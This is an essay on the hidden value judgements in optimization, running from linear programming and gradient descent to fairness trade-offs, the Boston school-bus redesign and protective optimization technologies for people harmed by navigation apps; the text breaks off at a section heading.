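# Normative commitments hidden in the language of optimization and optimizers

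## What an optimization problem is and how its vocabulary spread

In mathematics, optimization means finding an option from a given set that gives the highest or lowest value of a chosen formula. Oil refiners use it to blend petrol, transit agencies to plan bus routes, and engineers to train neural networks. The vocabulary has also spread beyond mathematics. Economists say that consumers maximize utility, biologists say that natural selection optimizes organisms, and researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about trained models that are themselves "optimizers".

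Someone who says that a system optimizes assumes certain facts, for instance that the system could have ended up in some other state. They also make normative commitments, which are judgements they take for granted about what matters, who counts or who decides. Both kinds of assumption are easy to miss in a sentence like "the new schedule is optimal". They are easier to find in the mathematics, because whoever set up the problem had to write at least some of them down.

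### The standard form

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, define an optimization problem in the usual textbook way:

$$\text{maximize } f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0, \quad h_j(x) = 0$$

Here $x$ is the decision variable, the number or list of numbers that someone can set. The $g_i$ and $h_j$ are constraints, and the values of $x$, or options, that satisfy all of them make up the feasible set. The objective function $f$ gives each option a score. A solution is a feasible option that no other feasible option outscores. There may be several solutions or none. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* allows for constraints that rule out every option and for scores that improve without limit.

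Suppose a bakery has to decide how many batches of bread, $x$, and of cake, $y$, to bake tomorrow. A batch of bread takes one hour of oven time and 3 kilos of flour and earns 20 euros. A batch of cake takes two hours and 2 kilos and earns 30 euros. The bakery has 8 oven hours and 12 kilos of flour. The problem is to maximize $20x + 30y$ subject to $x + 2y \le 8$ and $3x + 2y \le 12$, with neither number below zero. The feasible set is a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 3). Since every formula is linear, at least one corner reaches the maximum, so we only need to check those four. They earn 0, 80, 120 and 130 euros respectively, so the optimal plan is two batches of bread and three of cake.

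A ninth oven hour would raise the best profit to 142.50 euros, so at the margin an hour is worth 12.50. Economists call this figure a shadow price. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) reports that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich called such figures "objectively determined valuations". They are objective only once somebody has chosen the goal. If the bakery instead scores its plans by people fed, with 30 for a batch of bread and 10 for a batch of cake, the best plan with the same oven and flour is four batches of bread and no cake. The oven is then idle half the day, so the shadow price of an oven hour is zero.

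### Loss, gradient descent and reward

Fitting a line to data has the same form. In Laufer and colleagues' version, the decision variables are the line's slope and intercept, the feasible set contains every pair of real numbers, and the objective, this time to be minimized, is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. Instead of two variables, a neural network has millions or billions of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its objective function is usually called the loss and measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model in its first stage of training, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

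A model usually has too many possible parameter settings to try them all. *Numerical Optimization*, a chapter of a data science textbook, calculates that a model with only four features and a hundred candidate values for each would require 100 million evaluations of the average loss. Gradient descent avoids this search by using the slope of the loss. For example, a model might multiply its input by a single parameter $w$ and have one data point, in which an input of 2 should give 6. The loss is $(2w - 6)^2$. At $w = 0$ the loss is 36 and its slope is −24, so raising $w$ will lower it. *Math for Deep Learning* (Kneusel, 2022) writes the update rule as $W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\Delta W$, which subtracts the slope times a small step size $\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ moves to 2.4 and the loss drops to 1.44. The next step takes $w$ to 2.88 and the loss to about 0.06, and further steps bring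 $w$ arbitrarily close to 3. A real training run does this for all the parameters at once, usually estimating the slopes from a small batch of data each time.

Training a neural network produces a "solution" in a rather weak sense. Boyd and Vandenberghe class such training among local methods, which provide no information about how far the final point is from the best one. The training loss is also only a stand-in for the error on new data. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes the two and plots their curves with the lowest points in different places.

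Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores and doesn't require right answers for it to copy. The model acts, by playing a move or writing an answer, and a program, a person or another model returns a number, the reward. In the simplest methods, the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make actions that scored above average more probable and those that scored below average less probable. Suppose a model writes two answers to a maths question and the grader gives the first 1 and the second 0. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the words of the first answer somewhat more likely and the words of the second less likely. Training pushes up the expected reward. The reward enters the calculation as a multiplier on the change to the parameters, so the model need not receive it as an input or represent it internally.

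### Prescribing and describing

The solution to the bakery's problem is a piece of advice. *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1966), first printed in 1953, opens with the economist John Neville Keynes's distinction between a science of what is, a science of what ought to be, and an "art", meaning rules for attaining a given end. Optimal plans belong to the art. The baker can use the plan to earn the most, but it doesn't establish whether the baker should want to.

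People also use the same mathematics without meaning to advise anyone, and then, as Laufer and colleagues put it, optimization "describes rather than dictates". Much of the economist Paul Samuelson's Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), is about this use. Its simplest example is light, which reflects off a mirror along the path that takes the least time. The same principle explains how a ray bends when it enters water, which the schoolbook rule about equal angles does not cover. Samuelson's economic example is a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs. If the firm maximizes profit, its ninety-nine demand curves all derive from one revenue function, and an economist can predict things nobody has observed. For example, if a higher price for fertilizer makes the firm buy more caviar, a higher price for caviar must make it buy more fertilizer.

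So a description in terms of maximizing can have real content. Samuelson also saw two ways for it to go wrong. One is to credit the falling apple with choice, a "reverse version of the Pathetic Fallacy". The other is to leave the maximand, the thing supposedly maximized, without an independent definition. Some economists insisted that people maximize utility but, when pressed, defined utility as whatever people's behaviour maximized, which reduced their claim to "people do what they do".

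Friedman gave the best-known defence of such descriptions. In a passage quoted in an essay on the website Evonomics, he says that expert billiard players shoot as if they knew the formulas for the balls' paths. Nobody supposes that they do the calculations. Friedman bases the hypothesis on the belief that players who could not reach much the same result would not be experts. Boyd and Vandenberghe similarly say that treating people as maximizing expected utility, and organisms as maximizing reproductive success, gives "very crude models" that "often work very well".

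That reply works well for predicting the next shot on an ordinary table, but less well if someone tilts the table. A player who really worked from the formulas could include the tilt and adjust at once, while a player relying on ten thousand hours of habit might miss for a week. An as-if description that fits both players under familiar conditions can't show which of them would adapt to unfamiliar ones, and much of the argument about AI systems concerns unfamiliar conditions.

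Some uses fall between advice and description. Koopmans remarked that studies of optimal economic growth mostly have no identifiable client and no obvious objective function. Economists try out various objectives to see what future each would imply, so the ranking of outcomes is itself being evaluated. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had refused on ethical grounds to give the welfare of later generations less weight. Koopmans preferred not to settle the matter in advance, since most decision-makers would first want to know what a given objective would require them to do.

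### From logistics to alignment

The modern vocabulary comes largely from military planning. George Dantzig recalled in an interview (*George Dantzig*, from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research) that during the Second World War the American Air Staff called its plans for deploying, supplying and training forces "programs". The "programming" in "linear programming" refers to such plans, not to computer code. Koopmans suggested the name to Dantzig on a beach in Santa Monica in 1948.

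Dantzig recalls in *Linear Programming*, a memoir of the field's beginnings, that planners before 1947 had no objective function. They used ground rules issued by whoever was in charge. A commander asked for the goal would say it was to win the war. If pressed for detail, a Navy man might say that the way to win was to build battleships, and building battleships soon became the goal. In Dantzig's account, planners worked this way because nobody could have computed anything better. There are 70! ways to assign 70 men to 70 jobs, which is more than $10^{100}$ and too many to compare one by one. In mid-1947 Dantzig replaced the ground rules with an explicit objective function, and that summer he proposed the simplex method, which made such problems solvable in practice. By October 1948 the group was called Project SCOOP, for Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs (INFORMS, 2007).

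Writing the aim down as a formula was more candid, since others could now read and dispute it. It also moved some of the commander's authority to whoever wrote the formula.

Economists took up the tools almost immediately. Koopmans, who had worked on wartime shipping, met Dantzig in June 1947 and spread the method among younger colleagues. By 1951 Koopmans was treating resource allocation in a competitive economy as "the solution of a vast linear programming problem", in the words of the Nobel committee's *Award ceremony speech*. He was using a technique for planners to describe a market, which has no planner to solve that problem.

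When Dantzig first presented linear programming to a meeting of economists and statisticians, Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. John von Neumann replied that Dantzig had stated his axioms, and that people should use the method if their application satisfied them and not otherwise. The word "optimize" has since spread to many settings without those axioms. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht traces part of this spread, from wartime computing through linear programming and game theory to machine learning. According to a review by Bultheel (2026), Recht's *The Irrational Decision* concludes that people cannot optimize a decision when they cannot settle on one goal or cannot quantify it.

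AI research also had a wartime inheritance, which Agre (1997) traces partly to devices such as gun trackers, which engineers could describe as having goals and anticipating the future. By the 2000s, this goal-directed language had merged with the language of optimization in writing about the risks of advanced AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence" for what he hoped to see built. In a later essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he described reaching the general notion of an optimization process from three cases: human intelligence, natural selection and a device in his unfinished story that forced a chosen outcome. Each, he wrote, "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

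This reversed the engineer's usage. Boyd and Vandenberghe explain that with an ordinary optimization problem, "you articulate what you want" and leave the choice of $x$ to an algorithm. In Yudkowsky's usage, an observer may start from the outcome and infer what the process was aiming at. The objective function is then the observer's hypothesis rather than something a person wrote down.

Philip Agre, who took a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory before moving to the social sciences, argued that AI researchers switched between the formal and everyday meanings of terms like "planning". Formally, a plan was a data structure much like a computer program, but in everyday use the word covered any order in anyone's behaviour. A critic who doubted the data structure therefore seemed to be denying that behaviour had any order at all. Agre thought the vocabulary guided what researchers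 built and also limited what they could notice. As a student, Agre repeatedly tried to find a new approach to how machines learn concepts and kept arriving at the same piece of mathematics. Agre proposed a "critical technical practice" as the remedy, which Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, describes as technical work that questions its own foundations and uses that questioning to open new technical possibilities. Practitioners would work out what problems a mistaken assumption should cause, then look for those problems in working systems.

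Agre's example was planning, but "optimize" also has both a formal meaning and everyday ones. Formally, it refers to the problem set out above. In everyday use, it can mean improving something, pursuing a goal or just reaching an unlikely outcome.

### Four things an optimization claim needs

To keep the two aspects separate, it helps to ask whether a claim that something optimizes comes with each of the following, and who supplied it.

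1. There must be options. Koopmans held that a genuine optimization problem arises only where there is more than one way to the same end.
2. There must be a ranking of the options, whether somebody wrote it down as an objective function or an observer inferred it.
3. There must be a chooser, meaning whatever does the selecting. It may be a person, an algorithm or a process with no mind at all.
4. There must be a baseline, an assumed distribution of outcomes if no optimization took place. The standard form has no line for this, but Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs one in order to count how improbable a result was.

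The bakery easily meets the first three conditions, and what the baker would have made without the calculation can serve as the fourth. A ball rolling down a slope meets fewer of them. Physicists can rank its conceivable paths by a formula, but the ball could not have taken any other path, and nothing chose the one it took.

A language model is a harder case because there are two claims to check. The first, that its training is optimization, has all four elements: the options are parameter settings, the loss or reward ranks them, gradient descent selects among them, and the untrained network provides a baseline. The second, that the trained model optimizes something when it answers a question, needs the same four elements. The options would be answers or plans, the network would select among them, and someone would have to show what ranks them. The training loss cannot simply be assumed to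 do this, since it ranked parameter settings.

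## What is decided before a solution can be called optimal

The bakery's options and prices were given. In practice someone has to supply them, and the answer can be absurd even when the arithmetic is right. An early exercise in linear programming was to find the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. Kun (2026) reports in *Irrational Decision Book Review* that a team of human "computers" spent 120 person-days solving such a problem by hand. In BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht says the cheapest diet consisted of flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk, and adds, "You wouldn't call that a diet." The
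 problem allowed this answer because it had no constraint requiring the food to be worth eating.

Laufer and colleagues divide the work of applying optimization into four steps: modelling, measurement, computing and application. Suppose a city wants better bus routes. Its analysts first build a model by choosing an objective, constraints and what the city can change. They then attach numbers to it, recording each bus's capacity, route and fuel level and leaving out everything else about it. Next they compute an answer, often by solving an easier problem instead or by accepting a plan that is only close to the best. Finally, someone decides that the answer is a good enough reason to move the bus stops. The new routes change where people travel, which changes what the analysts will measure next time.

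### Where the choices go wrong

Laufer and colleagues describe six problems that people tend to neglect when using optimization. One is that a model may leave out a value. For example, a shirt company that minimizes the cost of its textiles may buy from a factory with dangerous working conditions. The formula is the same whether the analysts never thought about the workers or left them out on purpose, so a critic who wants to assign blame has to look beyond the model.

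Analysts can also draw the boundaries of a decision in the wrong place. A transit authority might first decide how many motorway lanes to reserve for car-sharers and then set the tolls. But the toll affects how many people drive, which affects how useful the reserved lanes are, so two choices that are each optimal separately can work poorly together.

The same thing can happen over time. PredPol, a commercial program later renamed Geolitica, used past crime data to recommend where police should patrol, and critics accused it of amplifying old biases. A simple example shows the mechanism. Two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either would record ten offences a week. Past records happen to show 60 offences in the north and 50 in the south. If the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, it goes north every week, and after ten weeks the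 records stand at 160 and 50. Each week's choice was the best one according to the records, but the records became a worse guide each time. (This assumes that offences enter the records only when a patrol finds them. Reports from residents would weaken the effect.)

Many models represent only one decision-maker. "Workforce optimization" software is used to allocate, promote and pay employees in ways that keep them and get more work out of them at the lowest cost. The model treats employees' hours as decision variables for the manager to set. A board with a union representative might choose a different objective and spend more of the company's earnings on wages. People outside the company, such as those living downstream of its factory, may have no say. Optimization can also shift power among managers. Laufer and colleagues quote a 1989 article on why many financial firms did not use software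 to choose their investments. The article's main explanation was political, because using the software properly meant reorganizing the firm and how it managed investments.

Firms had another reason to hesitate. Harry Markowitz's method for choosing a portfolio picks the mix of assets with the best expected return for a given risk, but in practice measurement error made it do worse than human investors, and worse even than splitting the money equally. Suppose ten equally risky shares all have a true expected return of 5 percent, while the estimates range from 2 to 9. An optimizer that treats the estimates as exact will favour the share at 9, which has the largest error, and the investor can still expect only 5. A more thorough search doesn't help, since it finds the most overestimated share more reliably. Errors can also be consistently biased in one direction, as they were in a health-care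 algorithm that used patients' costs as a measure of their needs.

The computing step also has pitfalls. The bakery's best profit with a ninth oven hour was 142.50 euros, but that plan calls for 1.5 batches of bread and 3.75 of cake. Allowing fractions of a batch is a relaxation, which means enlarging the feasible set to make a problem easier. If the baker can only make whole batches, the best plan is one batch of bread and four of cake, which earns 140 euros. Rounding the fractional plan down gives one of bread and three of cake, which earns only 110 euros. Using a relaxation is fine, but Laufer and colleagues object to calling the result optimal without disclosing the relaxation.

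### Objectives, constraints and weights

Even when analysts include every relevant value, they have to decide where in the model to put it. Laufer and colleagues compare a city that hires private bus companies with one that runs its own buses. The companies maximize profit subject to a contract that requires some service to poor neighbourhoods. The public agency maximizes access subject to a budget. Both arrangements take account of money and access, but they can produce very different bus networks. Suppose there are three possible plans, scored for profit and for access:

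| Plan | Profit | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 10 | 40 |
| Mixed | 6 | 60 |
| Public | 1 | 80 |

The commercial plan yields the highest profit. The mixed plan yields the highest profit among plans with access of at least 50, and the public plan provides the most access among plans that don't make a loss. Each plan is optimal for its own objective and constraints, although the city and its buses are the same in all three cases.

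A solution gains nothing by exceeding a constraint. Suppose someone proposes a fourth, "minimal" plan, with a profit of 7 and access of 50. It becomes the optimal plan under the rule that access must be at least 50, because the mixed plan's extra ten points of access don't count. Solutions therefore tend to only just meet their constraints. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilized flats in a tower will usually include only the required number.

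The city could instead combine the two goals by scoring each plan as profit plus $w$ times access. The commercial plan scores highest if $w$ is below 0.2, the public plan if $w$ is above 0.25, and the mixed plan if $w$ is between those values. The minimal plan never scores highest, because the commercial plan outscores it whenever $w$ is below 0.3 and the mixed plan outscores it whenever $w$ is above 0.1. So the choice between a constraint and a weight can affect the outcome as much as the size of the weight does.

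Some values make bad objectives. Car makers advertise safety as their highest goal, but a car is safest if it never leaves its parking space. Other values seem wrong to trade off at all. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends that AI systems keep rules on matters like privacy and deception separate from softer preferences, because otherwise a fluent, useful answer can make up for a breach of privacy. But *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) points out that a boundary may exclude options of high value, so someone has to evaluate the constraints too. For example, if the city required access of at least 61, it would reject the mixed plan for missing by one point.

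All four plans are Pareto optimal, meaning that the city cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, Champion (2025) compares methods that build priorities into the search with methods that first map the Pareto-optimal options and apply priorities afterwards. Champion argues that both reliably find Pareto-optimal options. The mathematics can therefore rule out a plan that another plan beats on both goals, but it can't determine which of the remaining plans to choose.

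### Any decision is optimal for some objective

Laufer and colleagues' sixth problem is the use of the word "optimal" to justify a decision. The word can't do this by itself, because any decision at all is the solution to some optimization problem. The proof is short. Let $X$ be the set of options and $x^*$ the one that somebody wants to defend. Define

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = x^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

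Suppose $f$ gives $x^*$ a score of 1 and every other option in $X$ a lower score. Then $x^*$ is the only solution to maximizing $f$ over $X$. For example, a baker who burns all the flour has acted optimally if the objective awards one point for doing so and less for anything else.

That objective would fool nobody, but people can do the same thing less obviously by narrowing the feasible set until little but the option they prefer is left, or by adjusting the weights until that option scores highest. Laufer and colleagues also note that replacing "maximize" with "minimize" turns the worst strategy into an optimal one.

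Calling a decision optimal therefore rules nothing out until we know the objective. Samuelson made a similar complaint about economists defining utility as whatever people maximize. The claim becomes informative when something other than the decision fixes the objective. If the city commits in advance to scoring plans by profit plus some positive weight times access, no such weight makes a plan with a profit of 5 and access of 50 optimal, because the mixed plan scores higher on both. So it matters whether the objective came before the decision and whether it could have ruled that decision out. Even then, the objective may be a bad one, as when a burglar plans an optimal route.

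### Values that will not fit into one function

The difficulty so far has been that there are too many possible objectives, but some combinations of values can't all be satisfied by any objective. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 of the first group would repay a loan but only 30 of the second. A lender who could predict perfectly who would repay would make no errors in either group, but would approve them at different rates. To approve 45 from each, the lender must refuse at least 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and accept at least 15 in the second who won't. Equal approval rates and equal error rates are both recognized criteria of fairness. Champion reports that these two conflict with each other and with a third, that a given risk score should mean the same thing in every group. When the groups repay at different rates, satisfying one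 of the three means violating the others, except in special cases.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on similar results from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. A rough version of one, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with 100 people at welfare level 100 and assumes that this is at least as good as any number of people at level 3, whose lives are barely worth living. Raising the 100 to level 101 and adding a crowd of people at level 1 seems no worse, because nobody has lost anything and the newcomers' lives are worth living. If the crowd is large enough, moving everyone to level 2 also seems no worse, because it removes the inequality. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is plainly an improvement. The result is a huge population at level 3 that is better than the original 100 people,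 which contradicts the starting assumption.

Every step seems reasonable, but no objective function can be consistent with them all. Eckersley thinks this matters for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives, including one that allocates doctors' time or a health service's money. Weights don't solve the problem. For example, a weight that balances total against average welfare at today's population may make the average irrelevant once the population grows. Having a machine learn its objective from human feedback doesn't help either if it still learns a complete ranking.

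Eckersley proposes letting the ranking have gaps, so that a system can treat two outcomes as incomparable. At least two of the comparisons in the steps above have to be uncertain to escape the contradiction, because the comparisons form a ring, and if all but one of them hold, together they settle the last one. A system with gaps in its ranking still has to act. Eckersley considers several options, such as asking a human, doing nothing or choosing at random, and finds none of them ideal.

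A single objective function is still possible if one rejects a step in the theorems, and some philosophers do accept that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small happy one. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into a machine while people disagree so much about it. That reply is a claim about who may settle the question, and it doesn't follow from the theorems.

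### Hard choices

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, focus on who decides what counts as optimal. They distinguish uncertainty about values from indeterminacy. Whether a family prefers 19 or 21 degrees may be uncertain when a thermostat is installed, but the thermostat can infer the answer from what they do. If a town has never considered whether quiet streets matter more than fast buses, there may be no answer to discover, however much data is collected about its residents.

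Dobbe and colleagues take the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" when neither is better but they aren't equal either. Suppose a council can pay for a playground or a fire station and can't say that either is better. If the two were exactly equal, adding one more swing would make the playground the better option. If it doesn't, they are probably on a par, and giving them the same score would misrepresent the choice. Chang had a single person's decision in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

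They then sort existing approaches to AI safety by comparing them to three philosophical views about when a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time stops being a heap. Some philosophers hold that there is an exact grain at which this happens, though we don't know which. The equivalent in AI is to assume that people have definite preferences and to collect data until a machine has learned them. Others hold that no fact could settle where the boundary is. Their counterparts in AI think that no scheme can rank all human values, and they often call for rejecting a system outright. A third group holds that a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one, much as engineers and regulators agree on definitions of fairness.

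Dobbe and colleagues find something missing in preference learning, refusal and standards. Learning preferences from behaviour may require surveillance. It isn't clear how refusal on its own would lead to anything better. Standards tend to leave the difficult part to whoever applies them. For example, a European proposal the paper cites left technical solutions partly to the provider's discretion. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to look for hard choices at every stage, give the people affected a way to dissent, and keep open the option of not building the system.

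This is a better account of how a disagreement should proceed than of how it should end. The council has to spend its money on something, and any procedure for ending the debate, such as a vote or an official's decision, gives some people more influence than others.

### Does writing the objective down help?

Some of these faults seem to come from careless use, and a more careful analyst would round the bakery's plan properly and allow for errors in the portfolio estimates. Laufer and colleagues accept that the choices built into an optimization need not cause harm. But a city cannot settle by careful analysis whether access is the aim of its buses or only a condition on making money.

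A defender of optimization can say that the city faces this choice anyway and that a formula at least makes it visible. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make this case for algorithms in general in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. It is often extremely hard to establish whether people discriminated when they made a decision. With the right requirements in place, outsiders can examine the whole process by which an algorithm decides, and having to specify it precisely exposes the trade-offs between values. *Against Predictive Optimization* is much less optimistic about software that predicts what individuals will do and uses those predictions to make decisions about them. It would treat any such system as illegitimate unless the developer can explain how it avoids a list of recurring flaws.

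In 2017 Boston's school district had a team from MIT redesign its bus routes and school start times with an algorithm. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes the redesign in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Under the old timetable, a start between 8 and 9 a.m. was the most common only among white students, 39 percent of whom had one. The new plan gave such a start to about 54 percent of each major racial and ethnic group. An official told Route Fifty, in *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses with an Algorithm* (2019), that the district could now understand "the cost and equity effects" of a policy. So far, this is what Kleinberg and colleagues would predict.

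But the plan would also have changed the start times of 84 percent of schools, moving some younger children from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against it. The protesters seem to have been mostly white and from richer areas, but the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer families would struggle to adjust. The district kept the new bus routes, which saved $3 million to $5 million a year, and dropped the new start times, which could have saved up to $15 million.

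Joichi Ito supported the protesting parents at the time, but in MIT Media Lab's *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI* he describes the plan as potentially the first real improvement in Boston's busing in decades. He thought people would have preferred the new schedule on the whole if they had understood what it was optimizing for, which he listed as teenagers' sleep, getting young children home before dark, special needs, cost and equity. The list doesn't mention letting families keep the hours they had arranged their lives around. Writing down an objective draws attention to what it includes, and people may not notice what is missing until they see the results.

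The Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* quotes parents and students who wanted the district to start from a different value, respect for families. They objected partly to how the district reached its decision, and adding a sixth item to the formula would not have addressed that objection.

Members of the MIT team later tried another approach in San Francisco, where students could start at as many as 18 different times. Lian explains in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that policymakers understand the objectives but can't solve the problem, while researchers have the algorithms but don't know enough about the policy. The team therefore built an interactive tool that let school officials explore different schedules. The result saves more than $5 million a year, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools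 Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). In a survey reported in *Surprise?* (2023), 5,773 families rated the new times 3.26 out of 5 on average, though the average among African American families was 2.98.

This suggests that explicit objectives work better when people can revise them after seeing what they imply. The evidence is weak, though, because San Francisco also had an easier start. It was under legal pressure to change its school hours, and its schools were online because of the pandemic, so there was less daily routine to disrupt.

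The economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) argues in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* that controversial systems usually achieve their objectives and that people disagree about the objectives themselves. On this view, debates about badly specified objectives miss the main conflict. In practice, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the objectives. Autor (2026), who reviewed Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction*, agrees that the public can judge such choices without understanding the algorithms. Autor writes that you don't have to be an automotive engineer to vote on who has the right of way at a crosswalk. If Kasy is right, publishing an objective is not enough, because the people affected also need some power to change it. Kasy's suggestions include panels of randomly selected citizens.

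Other recent books question how widely optimization should be used. *Optimal Illusions*, Krumme's own summary of a 2023 book, argues that optimizing a system removes its slack and makes it fragile, as when an airline schedules its flights too tightly. Publishers Weekly called the book muddled and complained that it never defines optimization. The definition matters here because a planner can include slack in the model. The bakery could require one oven hour to stay free in case of a breakdown. Much of what Krumme blames on optimization therefore comes from models that leave out breakdowns. Krumme's other warning, that optimizations are harder to undo than to put in place, is harder to answer by improving the model. Settlers took a couple of decades to clear the American West of bison for ranching, and Krumme expects restoration to take hundreds of years.

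According to Kun's summary of *The Irrational Decision*, Recht thinks people should optimize only when they have a single, measurable goal that is stable over time, and when the people concerned agree that a mathematical solution is good enough for practical purposes. Kun agrees with most of this, but thinks that these conditions have little to do with computers and that meeting them doesn't guarantee success. For example, designers of compilers, which translate programs into machine code, have clear measures of speed and memory use but still rely mostly on rules of thumb.

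Recht writes that "we can't optimize a trade-off" when people can't agree on an objective, in a passage quoted in Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*. That is slightly too strong, since optimization can still rule out plans that are worse than another on every count. But the claim fits Boston fairly well. Few people objected to buses driving fewer miles, and the district kept the routes, but there was no such agreement about when children should get up.

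## Costs that fall outside the objective, and tools for those who bear them

The Boston parents who disliked the new school timetable could at least complain to a district that answered to them. The makers of navigation apps didn't answer to the people of Leonia, a New Jersey borough a mile west of the George Washington Bridge. In WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the borough's police chief says that apps like Waze regularly steered thousands of cars a day through its streets, and that the force had only 18 officers. Waze looks for the fastest routes for its users, but the people who live along those routes may never have opened the app.

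Economists call the resulting cost an externality, which *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) defines as a cost or benefit of one person's decision that affects another person who had no say in it. Suppose a driver joins a busy road to save a minute and delays 1,200 other drivers by three seconds each. Together, the others lose an hour that the driver's decision doesn't take into account.

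Route-finding software can lower or raise a city's carbon dioxide emissions. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) reports simulations of city traffic that used recommendations from real services, including Google Maps and TomTom. In light traffic, the services reduced emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions only when few drivers followed them. As more drivers did, the reduction shrank, disappeared or became an increase.

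### The machine and the world

One of the six neglected problems that Laufer and colleagues identify is that a model can leave people out. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) ask what those people could do about it themselves. They start from the software engineer Michael Jackson's distinction between a machine and the world it works in. Requirements describe what should change in the world, while a specification describes what the machine should do, referring only to things it can sense or affect. Software can therefore meet its specification and still fail its requirements. For example, a program might divide police patrols fairly between districts, but if encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, the fair division still harms them more.

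To describe such failures, Kulynych and colleagues write $\theta$ for the system's settings and $U(\theta)$ for what the provider gains from them. $B(\theta)$ is the social utility, meaning the benefit to everyone and everything the system affects, and $\hat{B}(\theta)$ is the provider's version of it. They then imagine an unusually generous provider, who looks at all the settings that are Pareto optimal for $U$ and $\hat{B}$ and picks the one with the highest $\hat{B}$. Call this choice $\theta^*$, and let $\theta^\circ$ be what the same provider would choose if $\hat{B}$ were replaced by the true $B$. The externality is

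$$\Delta B = B(\theta^*) - B(\theta^\circ)$$

and it is harmful when it is negative. Suppose an app can either route cars through a town, which earns the company 8 and benefits drivers by 10, or keep them on the highway, which earns 6 and benefits drivers by 6. Routing through the town also costs its residents 7. A provider who counts only drivers compares 10 with 6 and picks the town. Counting residents too, the comparison is 3 with 6, so the highway is better and $\Delta B$ is −3. No one in this example was greedy. The loss comes entirely from leaving the residents out of $\hat{B}$. Under some simplifying assumptions, Kulynych and colleagues estimate that the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so doubling the error would make it about four times as large.

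This definition's baseline is the best version of the same system, not a world without the system. If a government runs a face-recognition network and knows $B$ exactly, $\Delta B$ is zero even though everyone has lost some privacy. Kulynych and colleagues count that loss as a harm, so their formula omits a harm they mean to include. People in Leonia might likewise prefer to compare their streets with how they were before the apps.

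### When the provider can't or won't help

Real providers may be less generous than the imaginary one. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, criticize AI safety experts for treating the harms of optimization as accidents caused by a wrong objective function or poor data. A company may have chosen its objective knowing that it would harm other people, and testing whether the system does what its programmers intended would then reveal nothing wrong. Making such a system fair may not help much. Uber, for example, could give every group of drivers the same chance of finding passengers while keeping all their wages as low as possible.

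Other providers are willing to address such problems but lack the means. The game Pokémon Go offered less to players in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods because of gaps in its map data, and its maker had trouble fixing this. Overdorf and colleagues would like regulation, taxation and democratic control to make companies take responsibility for such harms. Their proposal is for cases where that doesn't happen.

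They call it protective optimization technologies, or POTs. These are tools that let affected people act on a system from outside, without the provider's cooperation. Let $x$ be the inputs the system would normally receive, $x'$ the inputs after somebody has changed them, and $C$ the cost of the change. In Kulynych and colleagues' formulation, the affected people solve

$$\min_{x'} \{\, C(x \to x'),\; -B_{\text{pot}}(\theta^*) \,\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} U(x', \theta)$$

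One optimization problem is nested inside another. In the inner problem, the provider picks the settings $\theta$ that maximize $U$, as usual. The people solving the outer problem can alter some of the inputs, but they can't alter $U$ or choose $\theta$. They look for a change that takes few resources and makes the provider's best choice less harmful by their measure, $B_{\text{pot}}$.

People were doing this before anyone wrote down the formula. Uber drivers have switched off their apps together, waited for the apparent shortage to raise fares, and switched them back on. Residents troubled by Waze traffic have reported road closures to send drivers elsewhere. AdNauseam, a browser plug-in, automatically clicks on adverts to make advertisers' profiles of its users worthless.

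### Slowing down Leonia

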